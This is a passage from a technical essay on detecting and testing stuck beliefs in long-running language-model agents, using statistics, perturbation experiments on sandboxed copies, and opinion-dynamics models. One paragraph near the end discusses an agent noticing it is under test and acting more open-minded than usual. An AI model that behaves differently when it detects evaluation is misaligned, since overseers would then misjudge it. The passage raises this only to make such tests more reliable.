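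The instruction to commit raised similarity further, to 0.995, and made the runs 28 percent less variable than the filler did, but it didn't improve accuracy. Mehta and Datta call commitment premature only if it stops the agent from gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course, and they didn't observe an agent rejecting a correction in their experiments. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on most closed models.

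### Slower recovery

Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is about to change state abruptly. The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold. Suppose a credence fluctuates around its usual value, and *x*ₜ is its distance from that value at step *t*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = φ*x*ₜ + noise

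The closer φ is to 1, the slower the recovery. The correlation between one step and the next (the lag-one autocorrelation) is φ, and the variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². At φ = 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step and the variance is 1.3 times that of the noise. At φ = 0.99, it takes 69 steps to halve and the variance is 50 times that of the noise. An investigator who sees autocorrelation and variance both rising might conclude that the belief is about to shift.

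Slower recovery gives warning of only some transitions. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, distinguish transitions in which changing conditions destroy a state or make it unstable from those in which the state stays stable until an unusually large random fluctuation carries the system out of it. Slower recovery is a sign of the first kind but can be absent before the second. In the earlier five-state example, an agent leaning towards the database closes the case with the same probability, 0.2, each day, so no statistic from the preceding days can predict when that will happen.

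Even when a threshold is near, a jump can become likely while recovery still looks fairly normal. In the simplest example, when the distance to the threshold falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the recovery rate only halves, but the barrier that a fluctuation has to overcome to cause a jump falls to an eighth.

Rising variance and autocorrelation can also be false alarms. Chekroun and Lucarini analysed a system of two linked variables in which a parameter amplifies fluctuations but leaves the recovery rates unchanged. As they slowly raised the parameter, the variance grew about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997, although the system was no closer to a threshold. In a second paper, *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), they studied a climate model that can tip from a warm state into a frozen one. Near the threshold, recovery slowed, and clusters of unusually cold years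 lengthened much more than clusters of unusually warm years. They recommend using several indicators together. For an agent, a comparable indicator would be how often its credence swings towards a particular rival theory and how long it stays there.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sound theory can fail in practice. The paper first confirms that standard models of honey bee colony collapse slow down before the collapse. In simulations, the signs became statistically significant with 10,000 days of data, but reliable detection required longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. Real hive temperatures showed the expected rising trends, but these did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them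 slightly better.

None of these three papers tests the method on language-model agents, and belief loops complicate its use. Slower recovery is a sign that the present state is about to end, which is good news if that state is a wrong belief. A belief that is becoming more firmly stuck may fluctuate less. The method is better suited to an agent that is still undecided, because rising variance could mean that the agent is about to settle on a belief.

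A growing memory also slows recovery, even when there is no threshold. If the credence is an average of *n* notes, each new note has a weight of about 1/*n*, so φ is about 1 − 1/*n*. Going from 10 notes to 100 raises φ from 0.9 to 0.99. The variance falls over the same period because each note moves the average less, so an investigator should check variance too rather than act on autocorrelation alone.

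### When the belief is correct

Suppose a network fault causes the crashes. One copy of the server agent has worked this out, another has wrongly blamed the database, and both have written "cause found, no change" every day for a month. The stalled-progress rule raises an alarm for both. PoS gives both a score of 1 if they have closed the question and 0 if they forgot to take it off the list. Both have a martingale score of zero, and neither credence varies enough to calculate an autocorrelation. If either copy were restarted several times, its activations would probably be similar across restarts. None of these detectors takes the true cause as an input, so they can't distinguish two copies whose beliefs have moved in the same way.

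The alarms can still reduce the number of beliefs that need a proper test. Suppose an agent has 200 settled beliefs, ten of which are stuck, and a detector raises an alarm for eight of the ten and for 40 percent of the other 190. Fewer than one in ten of the resulting 84 alarms is correct. Testing those 84 beliefs finds eight of the ten stuck ones with less than half the work of testing all 200, whereas deleting them untested would also remove 76 good ones. The investigator can start with the beliefs that would do the most damage if wrong, and should also test a random sample of the 116 without alarms, since a wrongly closed question can have a perfect health score.

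## Testing a settled belief by perturbing it

An investigator can't tell from logs whether a belief that has stopped changing would still respond to evidence. To find out, they can give contrary evidence to copies of the agent and check what the copies believe some days later. The result is easy to misread because language-model loops settle into patterns for many reasons, and random sampling alone leads some copies to different beliefs.

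### What loops settle into

One of the simplest loops is a model that keeps rewriting the same text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase sentences, and then their own paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The sentences tended to fall into a two-step cycle. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again. The researchers scored this tendency with

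τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

where *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i* and *d* is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but these texts resembled the version from two rounds earlier more than the one just before.

The cycle persisted when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random each round, rotated between four models, or raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random. Their main setup did make settling easier, because it always carried forward the most probable of ten candidates.

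Loops that change what a text does can also settle. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to fix bugs in 40 short C++ programs for each of 20 problems, showing it only the current code. With random sampling turned off, a loop that returns to an earlier version of a program must repeat the same steps forever, so this is a rare case in which a finite log can prove that a loop has entered an absorbing set. Some runs reached a fixed point, for instance because the model reported no bugs. Others entered cycles in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes, and some two-step cycles alternated between correct and incorrect code.

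When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in the loop, making one small edit at a time and starting from correct programs, it broke correct code in 29 percent of steps and repaired incorrect code in 6 percent. With some random sampling, the rates were 21.6 and 2.0 percent. If this second pair of rates stayed constant, about 8 percent of programs, or 2.0/(2.0 + 21.6), would be correct in the long run. But the repair rate was only 0.7 percent in runs that began with incorrect code, so knowing whether a program is currently correct is not enough to predict the next step.

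Conversations show similar patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, each model's final messages fell into a distinct region, even after controlling for topic. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than their final messages in the same-model debates. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

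Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no task or outside information. Across 15 such runs of five models, the vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings narrowed. Thirteen kinds of intervention, including random disturbances every 30 rounds, did not reliably restore a coherent range of ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times as large, but its meanings moved even less from where they started. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated different nonsense. A single model reading its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the narrowing doesn't require several agents.

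These patterns of text or behaviour need not be beliefs. A paraphrasing cycle rewords a claim without changing it. Ko and Geiping also asked each model for its stance after every turn, and found that Grok 4.1's messages could become similar to its partner's while their stances stayed apart. Repetition can also be a fault in text generation. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, describe models that become trapped in a metastable region within one long answer and repeat the same sentence. Weakening the most persistent patterns in the model's internal state raised the share of answers that avoided collapse from 8 to 56 percent in one setting. A server agent that begins every report with the same words may have settled only into a style, so a test of whether its diagnosis has settled has to measure the diagnosis rather than the wording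 of the reports.

### How much text it takes to move a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how settled loops respond to a disturbance. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps. The software added each continuation to the end of the text (an *append* update) and kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted 20 to 400 tokens (up to about 300 words) from a different run of the same loop, with 200 runs for each length.

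Each disturbed run had an undisturbed twin that began from the same text. Comparing undisturbed runs with one another gave the stochastic floor, which is how often identical runs end differently through random sampling alone. To decide whether two runs had ended in the same place, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of each into a list of numbers representing their content, then sorted these lists into 12 clusters. Four measures of the disturbance give very different answers:

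| Measure | What it counts | Result at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw switching | Runs that end in a different cluster from their undisturbed twin | 67% |
| Net switching | Raw switching minus the stochastic floor | 32 points |
| Leaving the original basin | Runs that change cluster at the injection and end outside their original cluster | 28% |
| Staying in the new basin | Runs that change cluster at the injection and end in the cluster they jumped to | 16% |

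The stochastic floor, the rate of switching that would have happened anyway, was 35 percent. Raw switching includes this floor, so it overstates how easy the loop is to redirect. Raw switching passed 50 percent with passages of about 40 tokens. At 50 tokens it was 51 percent, so net switching was 16 points. Longer passages had a larger effect, but raw switching levelled off at around 67 percent.

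At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection, but only 32 of them ended in the cluster they had jumped to. Another 24 ended in a third cluster, and 13 returned to the original one. The 28 percent in the table is the share of all runs that jumped and ended outside their original cluster (32 + 24 out of 200). Kaplanski gives about 36 percent for the same measure, but only 34.5 percent of runs jumped at all, so the counts are more reliable.

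The loop's memory explains much of this recovery. With a limit of 12,000 characters, the inserted passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, and the text drifted back. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history kept in context and tried longer passages:

| Tokens inserted | Left the original basin | Stayed in the new basin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 53% | 29% |
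| 1,000 | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 78% | 41% |

A loop in which the effects of disturbances fade is harder to mislead for long, but corrections fade too. An agent with a wrong belief could therefore return to it after seeing good evidence, as easily as it could recover from bad evidence.

The fall from 51 to 32 percent in the last column is mostly an effect of when Kaplanski measured. About half of it arose because Kaplanski recorded the new cluster immediately after the injection, when much of the measured text was the inserted passage. After another 50 steps, the figures for the three longest passages were 53, 46 and 46 percent, and the fall was no longer statistically significant.

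The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to other agents. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, and the only other model tested was GPT-4.1-nano, from the same company. The starting texts came from only five families, so the 95 percent interval for the 40-token figure runs from about 9 to 242 tokens. The results also depend on how the text is clustered. At 400 tokens with the short memory, 10 percent of runs stayed in the new basin with four clusters, compared with 40 percent under a different clustering method. The most important limitation is that the experiment measured clusters of text, and the inserted passages were not evidence for or against anything.

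### Testing a belief with copies of the agent

The design also works for beliefs if the investigator replaces the text clusters with a measurement of the belief and the inserted passages with evidence. Suppose the server agent blames the database, and its two independent crash logs justify a credence of 0.9 in that explanation. The investigator saves the agent's files, context and scheduled tasks and the state of the servers, then starts many copies from this checkpoint. The copies should run in a sandbox, an isolated duplicate of the system, so they can't restart the real database.

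The copies then go into four groups:

| Group | What its copies receive | Likelihood ratio against the database theory | Warranted credence in the database theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A log with clear network errors at the time of a crash | 20 | 0.31 |
| Weak | A log with slightly slow network traffic | 2 | 0.82 |
| Neutral | An equally long log about disk space | 1 | 0.90 |
| Untouched | Nothing | none | 0.90 |

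An agent with a revisable belief should usually give up the database theory in the strong group and keep it in the others. A stuck agent keeps it in all four. The weak group detects agents that abandon the theory too easily. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) records a case in which Qwen2.5-7B changed its leading theory in response to contrary evidence too weak to justify the change.

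The neutral group separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of being interrupted by a new document. In one of Kaplanski's smaller experiments, with 50 runs per condition, off-topic text changed the final cluster in 24 percent of runs, and text from the same kind of loop changed it in 54 percent. Beliefs can also respond more to relevant text than to neutral text. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) held a patient's earlier record fixed and added subtle, moderate or strong signs of worsening or improvement. In more than 97 percent of cases, the model's risk estimate moved further as the evidence became stronger, while neutral and repeated information moved it little on average.

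The evidence should be true in the copies' environment. Network logs that the agent has never read are ideal. If the database really is at fault, there may be no strong, true evidence against the agent's belief that it is, so the investigator can give the sandbox a network fault instead and let it produce its own logs. An invented log might contradict the agent's other records, and the agent would then be right to distrust it.

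How the evidence arrives also matters. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that moved wrong claims, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A network log should therefore reach the server agent as a log, through the usual tool. The strong group is worth splitting in two, with the log placed directly in the context of some copies and left in the log folder for the others. If only the copies with the log in context change their minds, the agent still weighs evidence but has stopped finding it.

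### Checking that the copies are faithful

Copies restored from a snapshot can match one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Five copies restored from each snapshot matched one another in all 24 states. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20 percent. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved and restored it, every copy matched the original.

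The investigator should also compare untouched copies with the agent that keeps running, because comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this error. Exact agreement is often impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers, but the original should at least look like one of the untouched copies. After this check, each copy needs its own random numbers, because 35 copies that share them may all do the same thing and count as a single run.

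### Comparing the change with what the evidence warrants

The investigator should record each copy's final credence and how far it moved. Suppose the agent has counted its notes twice and reports a credence of 0.99 instead of the warranted 0.9. The strong log should divide its odds by 20, from 99 to 1 down to about 5 to 1, a credence of 0.83. An agent that stays at 0.99 has given the log no weight, whereas one that moves to 0.83 has given it full weight and still thinks the database is at fault because its starting credence was inflated.

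A convenient unit for this is the deciban, which *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses to measure how models respond to experimental results:

change in decibans = 10 log₁₀(new odds / old odds)

Dividing the odds by 20 lowers the log-odds by 13 decibans. In that study, every model's average change was in the right direction for both supporting and refuting results, but models given the same evidence changed by substantially different amounts. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) likewise found that models roughly follow Bayes' rule but deviate from it predictably, even when the prompt tells them to follow it.

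A shortfall may therefore come from the model itself rather than the agent's history. To check, the investigator can give a fresh copy of the model the two original crash logs and then the strong network log. If the fresh copy's belief shifts by 11 decibans and the beliefs of copies of the long-running agent shift by 1, something in the agent's accumulated memory is weakening its response to the evidence.

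The comparison should also include actions, because a copy of the agent might report a lower credence but keep restarting the database. Switching from one theory that blames the database to another doesn't count as a change of mind.

### How many copies to run

To compare the share of copies that drop the belief in two groups, the usual approximation for the number of copies in each is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

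where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Telling 35 percent from 67 percent, the floor and the plateau in Kaplanski's experiment, takes about 35 runs per group, or 140 for four groups. Telling 35 percent from 45 percent takes about 370 per group.

Beliefs may need fewer runs than text clusters because an undisturbed belief may change less often. If 5 percent of untouched copies and 50 percent of the strong group drop the database theory, the formula gives 12 copies per group. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, so about 20 per group is safer.

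The investigator should compare these shares directly, without pairing each disturbed copy with an untouched one. Suppose 10 percent of untouched copies and 80 percent of the strong group drop the theory, a difference of 70 points. Random pairs of one copy from each group disagree 74 percent of the time, and random pairs of untouched copies disagree 18 percent of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 56 points, which understates the difference.

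If none of 35 copies in the strong group changes its belief, the chance that this evidence would change the belief could still be as high as about 8 percent. Even so, the result is good reason to call the belief stuck for practical purposes.

Testing many beliefs at this scale takes a lot of compute, so the investigator can work in stages. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms on robots, restores each checkpoint four times and increases this to 16 when the result is close to the decision threshold. Because a few successes in so few runs could be luck, it requires more than that before it treats a robot as able to recover. Similarly, if two out of four copies drop a belief, that is not enough to declare the belief revisable.

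Running more copies from one checkpoint makes the result more precise, but only for that checkpoint's history. To learn how the agent behaves in general, the investigator has to repeat the test from checkpoints taken on different days and, if possible, in different deployments.

### How the test can mislead

Changing an agent's notes is easily mistaken for persuading it. Kaplanski found this problem in loops with a *replace* update, in which each output becomes the entire next context. Inserting a passage in place of the model's output changed the final cluster in 90 to 98 percent of runs, but the passage had become the loop's entire memory. When the model saw the passage for one step but wrote the next state itself, the figure fell to between 12 and 32 percent. In append loops, where the earlier text survives either way, the gap was much smaller (54 to 70 percent against 36 to 40 percent).

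To test whether an agent can revise a belief, an investigator has to present the evidence as an observation and let the agent write its own notes about it. Editing the notes directly doesn't test this. If the investigator changes "database" to "network" in the server agent's notes and a copy of the agent then blames the network, the copy is only repeating the edit it read. Erasing Agent 7's note about stacking blocks had the same limitation.

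Stopping the test too early can also make a belief look easier to dislodge than it is. Suppose every copy in the strong group drops the database theory on reading the log, but each then has a 20 percent chance per day of returning to it for good because of its old notes. On average, 20 percent of the copies will have returned to the theory after one day, and 89 percent after ten. The test should therefore continue until the log has left the context and the agent has rewritten its notes several times. The first measurement should also wait until the agent has done some work of its own, because an answer given straight after the log may only repeat it.

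When copies return to the old database theory, their notes help to explain why. If the network log is missing from a copy's notes, the copy has forgotten the evidence, and a better memory might be enough. If the log is still there, the older notes are outweighing it.

Unequal follow-up can make a belief appear to harden over time. In a dialogue loop, Kaplanski inserted the same kind of text at step 5, 15 or 25 and measured the result at step 29. The switching rates were 72, 78 and 52 percent, respectively. The drop could mean that the conversation had become harder to redirect, but the last group also had only four steps to change, compared with 24 for the first. An investigator who tests the server agent in its first and fourth weeks should follow both sets of copies for the same number of days.

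Finally, the agent may notice the test because its clock has jumped, a service doesn't respond, or an unusually decisive log appears on a day when nobody changed anything. If this makes the agent more open-minded than usual, a stuck belief will look revisable. Keeping the clock, file formats and background activity realistic reduces this risk. The investigator can search the copies' reasoning for remarks about being tested, although an agent can notice a test without mentioning it. The investigator can also vary how realistic the sandbox is and see whether the result changes, or find occasions when strong contrary evidence reached the agent during real work and compare its response then with the copies' responses.

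## How much outside input keeps a belief revisable

Once tests on copies of the server agent have shown that its belief is stuck, an engineer can try to prevent later beliefs from getting stuck by making sure information keeps arriving from outside the loop. Simple models show how often it must arrive, and that even frequent input is useless if it would look the same whether the belief was true or false.

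### Giving every belief a way out

In the earlier five-state example, the server agent ended up fixed on the wrong explanation (L) two thirds of the time and on the right one (C) one third of the time. Suppose instead that each day an agent in L becomes undecided again with probability *ℓ*, and an agent in C does so with probability *c*. No state is absorbing any more, so the agent keeps moving between states, and the relevant quantity is the share of days it spends in each.

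In the long run, the agent must enter L as often as it leaves, and the same goes for C:

*ℓ* × (share of days in L) = 0.2 × (share of days leaning wrong)

*c* × (share of days in C) = 0.1 × (share of days leaning right)

The agent spends equally many days leaning each way, so dividing the first equation by the second gives

(share in L) / (share in C) = 2*c* / *ℓ*

| Daily leak from L | Daily leak from C | Fixed on the wrong answer | Fixed on the right answer | Case open |
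|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 15% | 54% |
| 10% | 1% | 13% | 65% | 23% |

An agent with no absorbing states can still spend most of its time fixed on the wrong answer. With a 1 percent leak from each state, it is fixed there about 60 percent of the time. Raising both leaks to 10 percent halves that figure, but it also halves the time spent on the right answer, so the ratio of wrong to right stays at 2 to 1. The agent does much better only when it escapes the false belief more readily than the true one.

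Evidence can produce this difference. Suppose the agent reopens a closed case whenever it sees a crash its explanation doesn't fit, and such crashes occur on 10 percent of days if the explanation is wrong and 1 percent if it is right. Then *ℓ*/*c* is 10, which is also the likelihood ratio of such a crash against the explanation. A ratio of 10 turns odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer into 5 to 1 in favour of the right one. Pure noise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

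Economists reached a related conclusion about populations of players who usually choose the best reply to one another but occasionally choose at random. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed that one stable outcome can prevail in the long run when random choices are rare and equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that which outcome prevails depends on how the rate of random choices varies between states. In their example, everyone earns 8 in one stable outcome and 6 in the other. If the rate is the same in every state, the population is almost always at 6, because more players have to deviate at once to leave that outcome. If players choose at random sufficiently less often when they are earning 8, the population is almost always at 8 instead. So an engineer who adds randomness to an agent can't predict which belief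 the randomness will favor without knowing how easily it dislodges each one.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) proposes injecting diversity into closed societies of agents by raising the sampling temperature or periodically adding a small amount of real-world data. Of the two, only the data can count against a false belief more than against a true one. In conversations that Kong and colleagues ran without outside information, removing the agents' memory or mixing models from different families worked no better than the random disturbances described earlier. They call for renewing such systems with new data, but they didn't test this, and they measured the range of ideas rather than the truth of any belief.

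### Mixing outside notes into a memory

The leaking chain represents a belief as a single state. To find how much outside input a whole memory needs, we can extend the earlier model, where an agent copies one random note and deletes another, by letting some new notes come from outside. This is a version of the *noisy voter model*.

The memory holds *M* notes, of which *k* are right. At each update, the agent deletes a random note. With probability 1 − *u*, it replaces that note with a copy of a random note from the memory as it stood before the deletion. With probability *u*, it writes a note based on outside input, which is right with probability *r*. The chances that the number of right notes rises or falls by one are

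up(*k*) = ((*M* − *k*)/*M*) × [(1 − *u*)*k*/*M* + *ur*]

down(*k*) = (*k*/*M*) × [(1 − *u*)(*M* − *k*)/*M* + *u*(1 − *r*)]

In the long run, the memory must move from *k* to *k* + 1 as often as it moves back. If π(*k*) is the share of time with *k* right notes, then π(*k*) × up(*k*) = π(*k* + 1) × down(*k* + 1), which rearranges to

π(*k* + 1)/π(*k*) = (*M* − *k*)(*k* + *a*) / [(*k* + 1)(*M* − *k* − 1 + *b*)]

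where *a* = *Mur*/(1 − *u*) and *b* = *Mu*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *u*). Multiplying these ratios together gives the *beta-binomial distribution*:

π(*k*) = (*M* choose *k*) × B(*k* + *a*, *M* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*)

Here B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) derives the same distribution by the same method for voters who copy one another and a few people who never change their minds.

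If outside notes are equally likely to support either theory, *a* and *b* are equal. When both are 1, the ratio above is exactly 1 for every *k*, so every split between the theories is equally common. Solving *Mu*/(2(1 − *u*)) = 1 gives the threshold

*u* = 2/(*M* + 2)

For 20 notes, the threshold is 1 in 11. Unanimity is the most common state below the threshold, and an even split is the most common above it. All 20 notes agree about 71 percent of the time at *u* = 1 percent, 10 percent of the time at the threshold, and only 1.4 percent of the time at *u* = 20 percent. *Zealots in the mean–field noisy voter model* (Khalil, San Miguel and Toral, 2017) gives an equivalent threshold in terms of the rates of random change and copying.

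Below the threshold, the memory is misleading because its entries agree on one theory for a long time, then switch to the other. Chinellato, de Aguiar and colleagues (2007) point out in *Dynamical Response of Networks under External Perturbations* that weak outside influence leaves a population with an opinion that seems strong but is arbitrary and can switch at random.

The same two probabilities determine the speed of recovery. The expected change per update is up(*k*) − down(*k*) = *u*(*r* − *k*/*M*) notes. The average gap between the share of right notes and *r* therefore shrinks by a fraction *u*/*M* with each update. It falls to about 37 percent of its original size after *M*/*u* updates, which matches the relaxation time that Chinellato and colleagues derive. For a memory of 20 notes, that is 220 updates at the threshold and 2,000 at *u* = 1 percent.

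The expected change is zero only when the share of right notes equals *r*. Over a long enough time, the average share is therefore *r* for any *u* above zero. More outside input makes long periods of error rarer but doesn't raise this average. The next table shows this for 20 notes and an outside source that is right 70 percent of the time.

| New notes from outside | Recovery time in updates | Average share of right notes | All 20 notes wrong | Most notes wrong |
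|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 70% | 19% of the time | 29% of the time |
| 1 in 11 | 220 | 70% | 1% | 23% |
| 50% | 40 | 70% | almost never | 7% |
| 100% | 20 | 70% | almost never | 2% |

At 1 percent, an agent could easily spend a whole deployment with 20 wrong notes, even though 70 percent of its notes are right on average over the long run. An engineer should therefore compare *M*/*u* with the length of the deployment before relying on that average.

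A larger memory makes the majority more likely to be right but slows recovery when it is wrong. With 200 notes and the same 1 in 11 from outside, the majority is wrong only about 4 percent of the time, but recovery takes 2,200 updates. Braha and de Aguiar prove that in very large populations the majority is right more often than the average voter, provided the fixed voters favour the truth. In an agent's memory, this advantage depends on the outside notes having independent errors.

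These figures also assume that the agent copies notes in proportion to their numbers. Strong language models in the naming game favoured the majority instead, and Kitching and colleagues show that agreement becomes more stable when a group's influence grows faster than its size. Suppose the agent retrieves three notes and follows the majority, and its outside source is still right 70 percent of the time. A large memory that starts entirely wrong then stays mostly wrong for a very long time unless at least about 17 percent of new notes come from outside. With proportional copying, any rate above zero would eventually be enough. The threshold of 2/(*M* + 2) is therefore only a minimum for a real agent.

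### Notes that never change

An engineer might instead lock some notes so that the agent can read them but not delete or rewrite them. Researchers who study opinion dynamics call people with permanently fixed opinions *zealots*. Adding one locked note for each theory to 20 ordinary notes has the same effect as the threshold rate, because the agent then copies a locked note 2 times in 22. Every split of the ordinary notes is then equally common.

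Adding a few more locked notes on each side keeps the split close to even. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) shows that the size of the fluctuations depends on the number of zealots, voters who never change their opinion, and hardly at all on the size of the population. With eight zealots on each side, the share of voters holding either opinion typically stays within about 12 percentage points of one half, whether there are a thousand ordinary voters or a million.

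By contrast, locking notes on only one side leaves agreement with that side as the only absorbing state. A single locked note for the database theory is enough. Kitching and colleagues explain that agreement can be permanent only if all the zealots share one opinion. Like the permanent anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, such a note changes where the belief ends up without making it more responsive to evidence.

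Even with locked notes on both sides, the engineer's choice of notes determines the average. Three locked notes for the network and one for the database produce an average share of 75 percent for the network, whatever is causing the crashes. Locked notes are useful for reminding the agent to test a neglected theory, but they add no information about which theory is true.

Arguing for the other side at random has the same limitation. *The noisy voter model under the influence of contrarians* (Khalil and Toral, 2018) describes a model in which each decision has some probability of going against another person's opinion instead of copying it. Near-unanimity stops being typical once that probability passes 1/(*N* + 1) in a population of *N*, or about 5 percent for 20 notes. An agent that 5 percent of the time wrote the opposite of what it had read would keep both theories in its notes, but it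 would contradict true notes as often as false ones.

A locked note also has to reach the agent to have any effect. Chinellato and colleagues allow for fractional zealots, which are active only part of the time. By the same reasoning, a locked note that the search tool returns half as often as an ordinary note counts as half a locked note.

### Resets, retests and limits on confidence

A reset sends the agent back to an earlier state, usually with empty notes. In the five-state chain, random resets are another leak that is equal for right and wrong answers, so two thirds of the closed cases are still wrong. Resets help when the agent is more likely to be right on the next attempt than on the last, or when an independent check makes a reset more likely if the answer is wrong.

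The first situation requires removing whatever misled the agent. In Xiao and Yu's experiments on dead-end searches, Qwen3-Next became much less willing to change strategy after only two failed steps, so a reset that keeps the last few steps in context may achieve little for a model like it. A reset may also achieve little if the agent still has the logs from which it drew its mistaken conclusion.

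In the second situation, the check must reject wrong conclusions more often than right ones. Suppose it rejects 90 percent of wrong conclusions and 10 percent of right ones, and the agent starts again after each rejection. Only 18 percent of the conclusions that pass are then wrong, compared with 67 percent without the check. The agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 32 days. A check that rejected both kinds equally often would add to the delay without improving the answers.

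Retesting works against the sampling trap. If the agent retries an abandoned tool in each session with probability *q*, whatever its notes say, and a recovered tool works with probability *s*, it has a 95 percent chance of seeing a success within *T* sessions when

*q* ≈ 3/(*sT*)

If a tool has recovered and now works 80 percent of the time, an agent needs to retry it in about 4 percent of sessions to notice the recovery within 100 sessions. That rate is enough only if one success persuades the agent to use the tool again.

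The retry rate must not fall too quickly. An agent that starts with a 10 percent chance of retrying and cuts it by a tenth after every session will average at most one retry, however long it runs. It has a 36 percent chance of never retrying, so abandonment is absorbing for some copies even though every session leaves some chance of a retry.

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) analyses this condition for the information cascades described earlier. It adds occasional "revealers", who ignore everyone else and act only on what they have seen themselves. For the server agent, a revealer would be a session that writes its conclusion from that day's logs and ignores all earlier notes. If the sessions' probabilities of being revealers add up to a finite total, revealers eventually stop appearing, and a wrong cascade can last forever.

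In the model, the best rate of sessions that use only their own logs is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the session number. When each day's logs point to the right cause 70 percent of the time, the formula gives about 24/*t*. At that rate, every session should use only its own logs for about the first three weeks, then about one in four around day 100 and one in forty around day 1,000. The chance of a wrong conclusion falls to roughly 7/*t*.

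This schedule assumes that the right answer never changes. An agent that follows it for three years would be slow to notice a new cause of the crashes, so a deployed agent needs to ignore its notes in a fixed minimum share of sessions. This causes a steady number of avoidable errors. If that share is 5 percent and 30 percent of those sessions reach the wrong conclusion, at least 1.5 percent of all conclusions will be wrong.

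A limit on credences deals with evidence that arrives but has too little effect. If the software never lets a credence go above 1 − ε or below ε, the number of independent contrary observations needed to bring a belief below 0.5 is at most the next whole number above

log((1 − ε)/ε) / log(*K*)

where each observation is *K* times more likely if the belief is false. With a limit of 0.99 and *K* = 10, two observations are enough, however long the agent has held the belief. With a limit of 0.999999, it takes six.

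The limit on credence has to apply to the value the agent uses in its next step. If the agent's notes still say "certainly the database" and the agent reasons from those words, storing a credence of 0.99 has no effect. The limit also doesn't help an agent that receives no contrary evidence, since a credence of 0.99 can stay fixed as easily as a credence of 1. A tight limit discards knowledge, because two misleading observations can then overturn a conclusion that a thousand accurate ones support.

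### What counts as outside

All these calculations depend on *u*, the share of notes that come from outside, which is easy to overestimate. A note can describe a real document or measurement and still add no outside input if the agent's belief determined which one it described.

An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how this happens. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" may propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. The answers are true and come from another person, but the actual rule, "any increasing numbers", gives the same answers, so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished the two. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same weakness in language models when they choose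 which evidence to test and then revise their hypotheses.

In a belief loop, the input must be able to come out differently if the belief is false, and the agent's belief must not filter out the cases where it would. The earlier search for "database error" fails this condition. A search for all errors in the hour before a crash meets it, even if the agent ran the search because it suspected the database. An agent may choose what to investigate as long as the result can contradict its belief.

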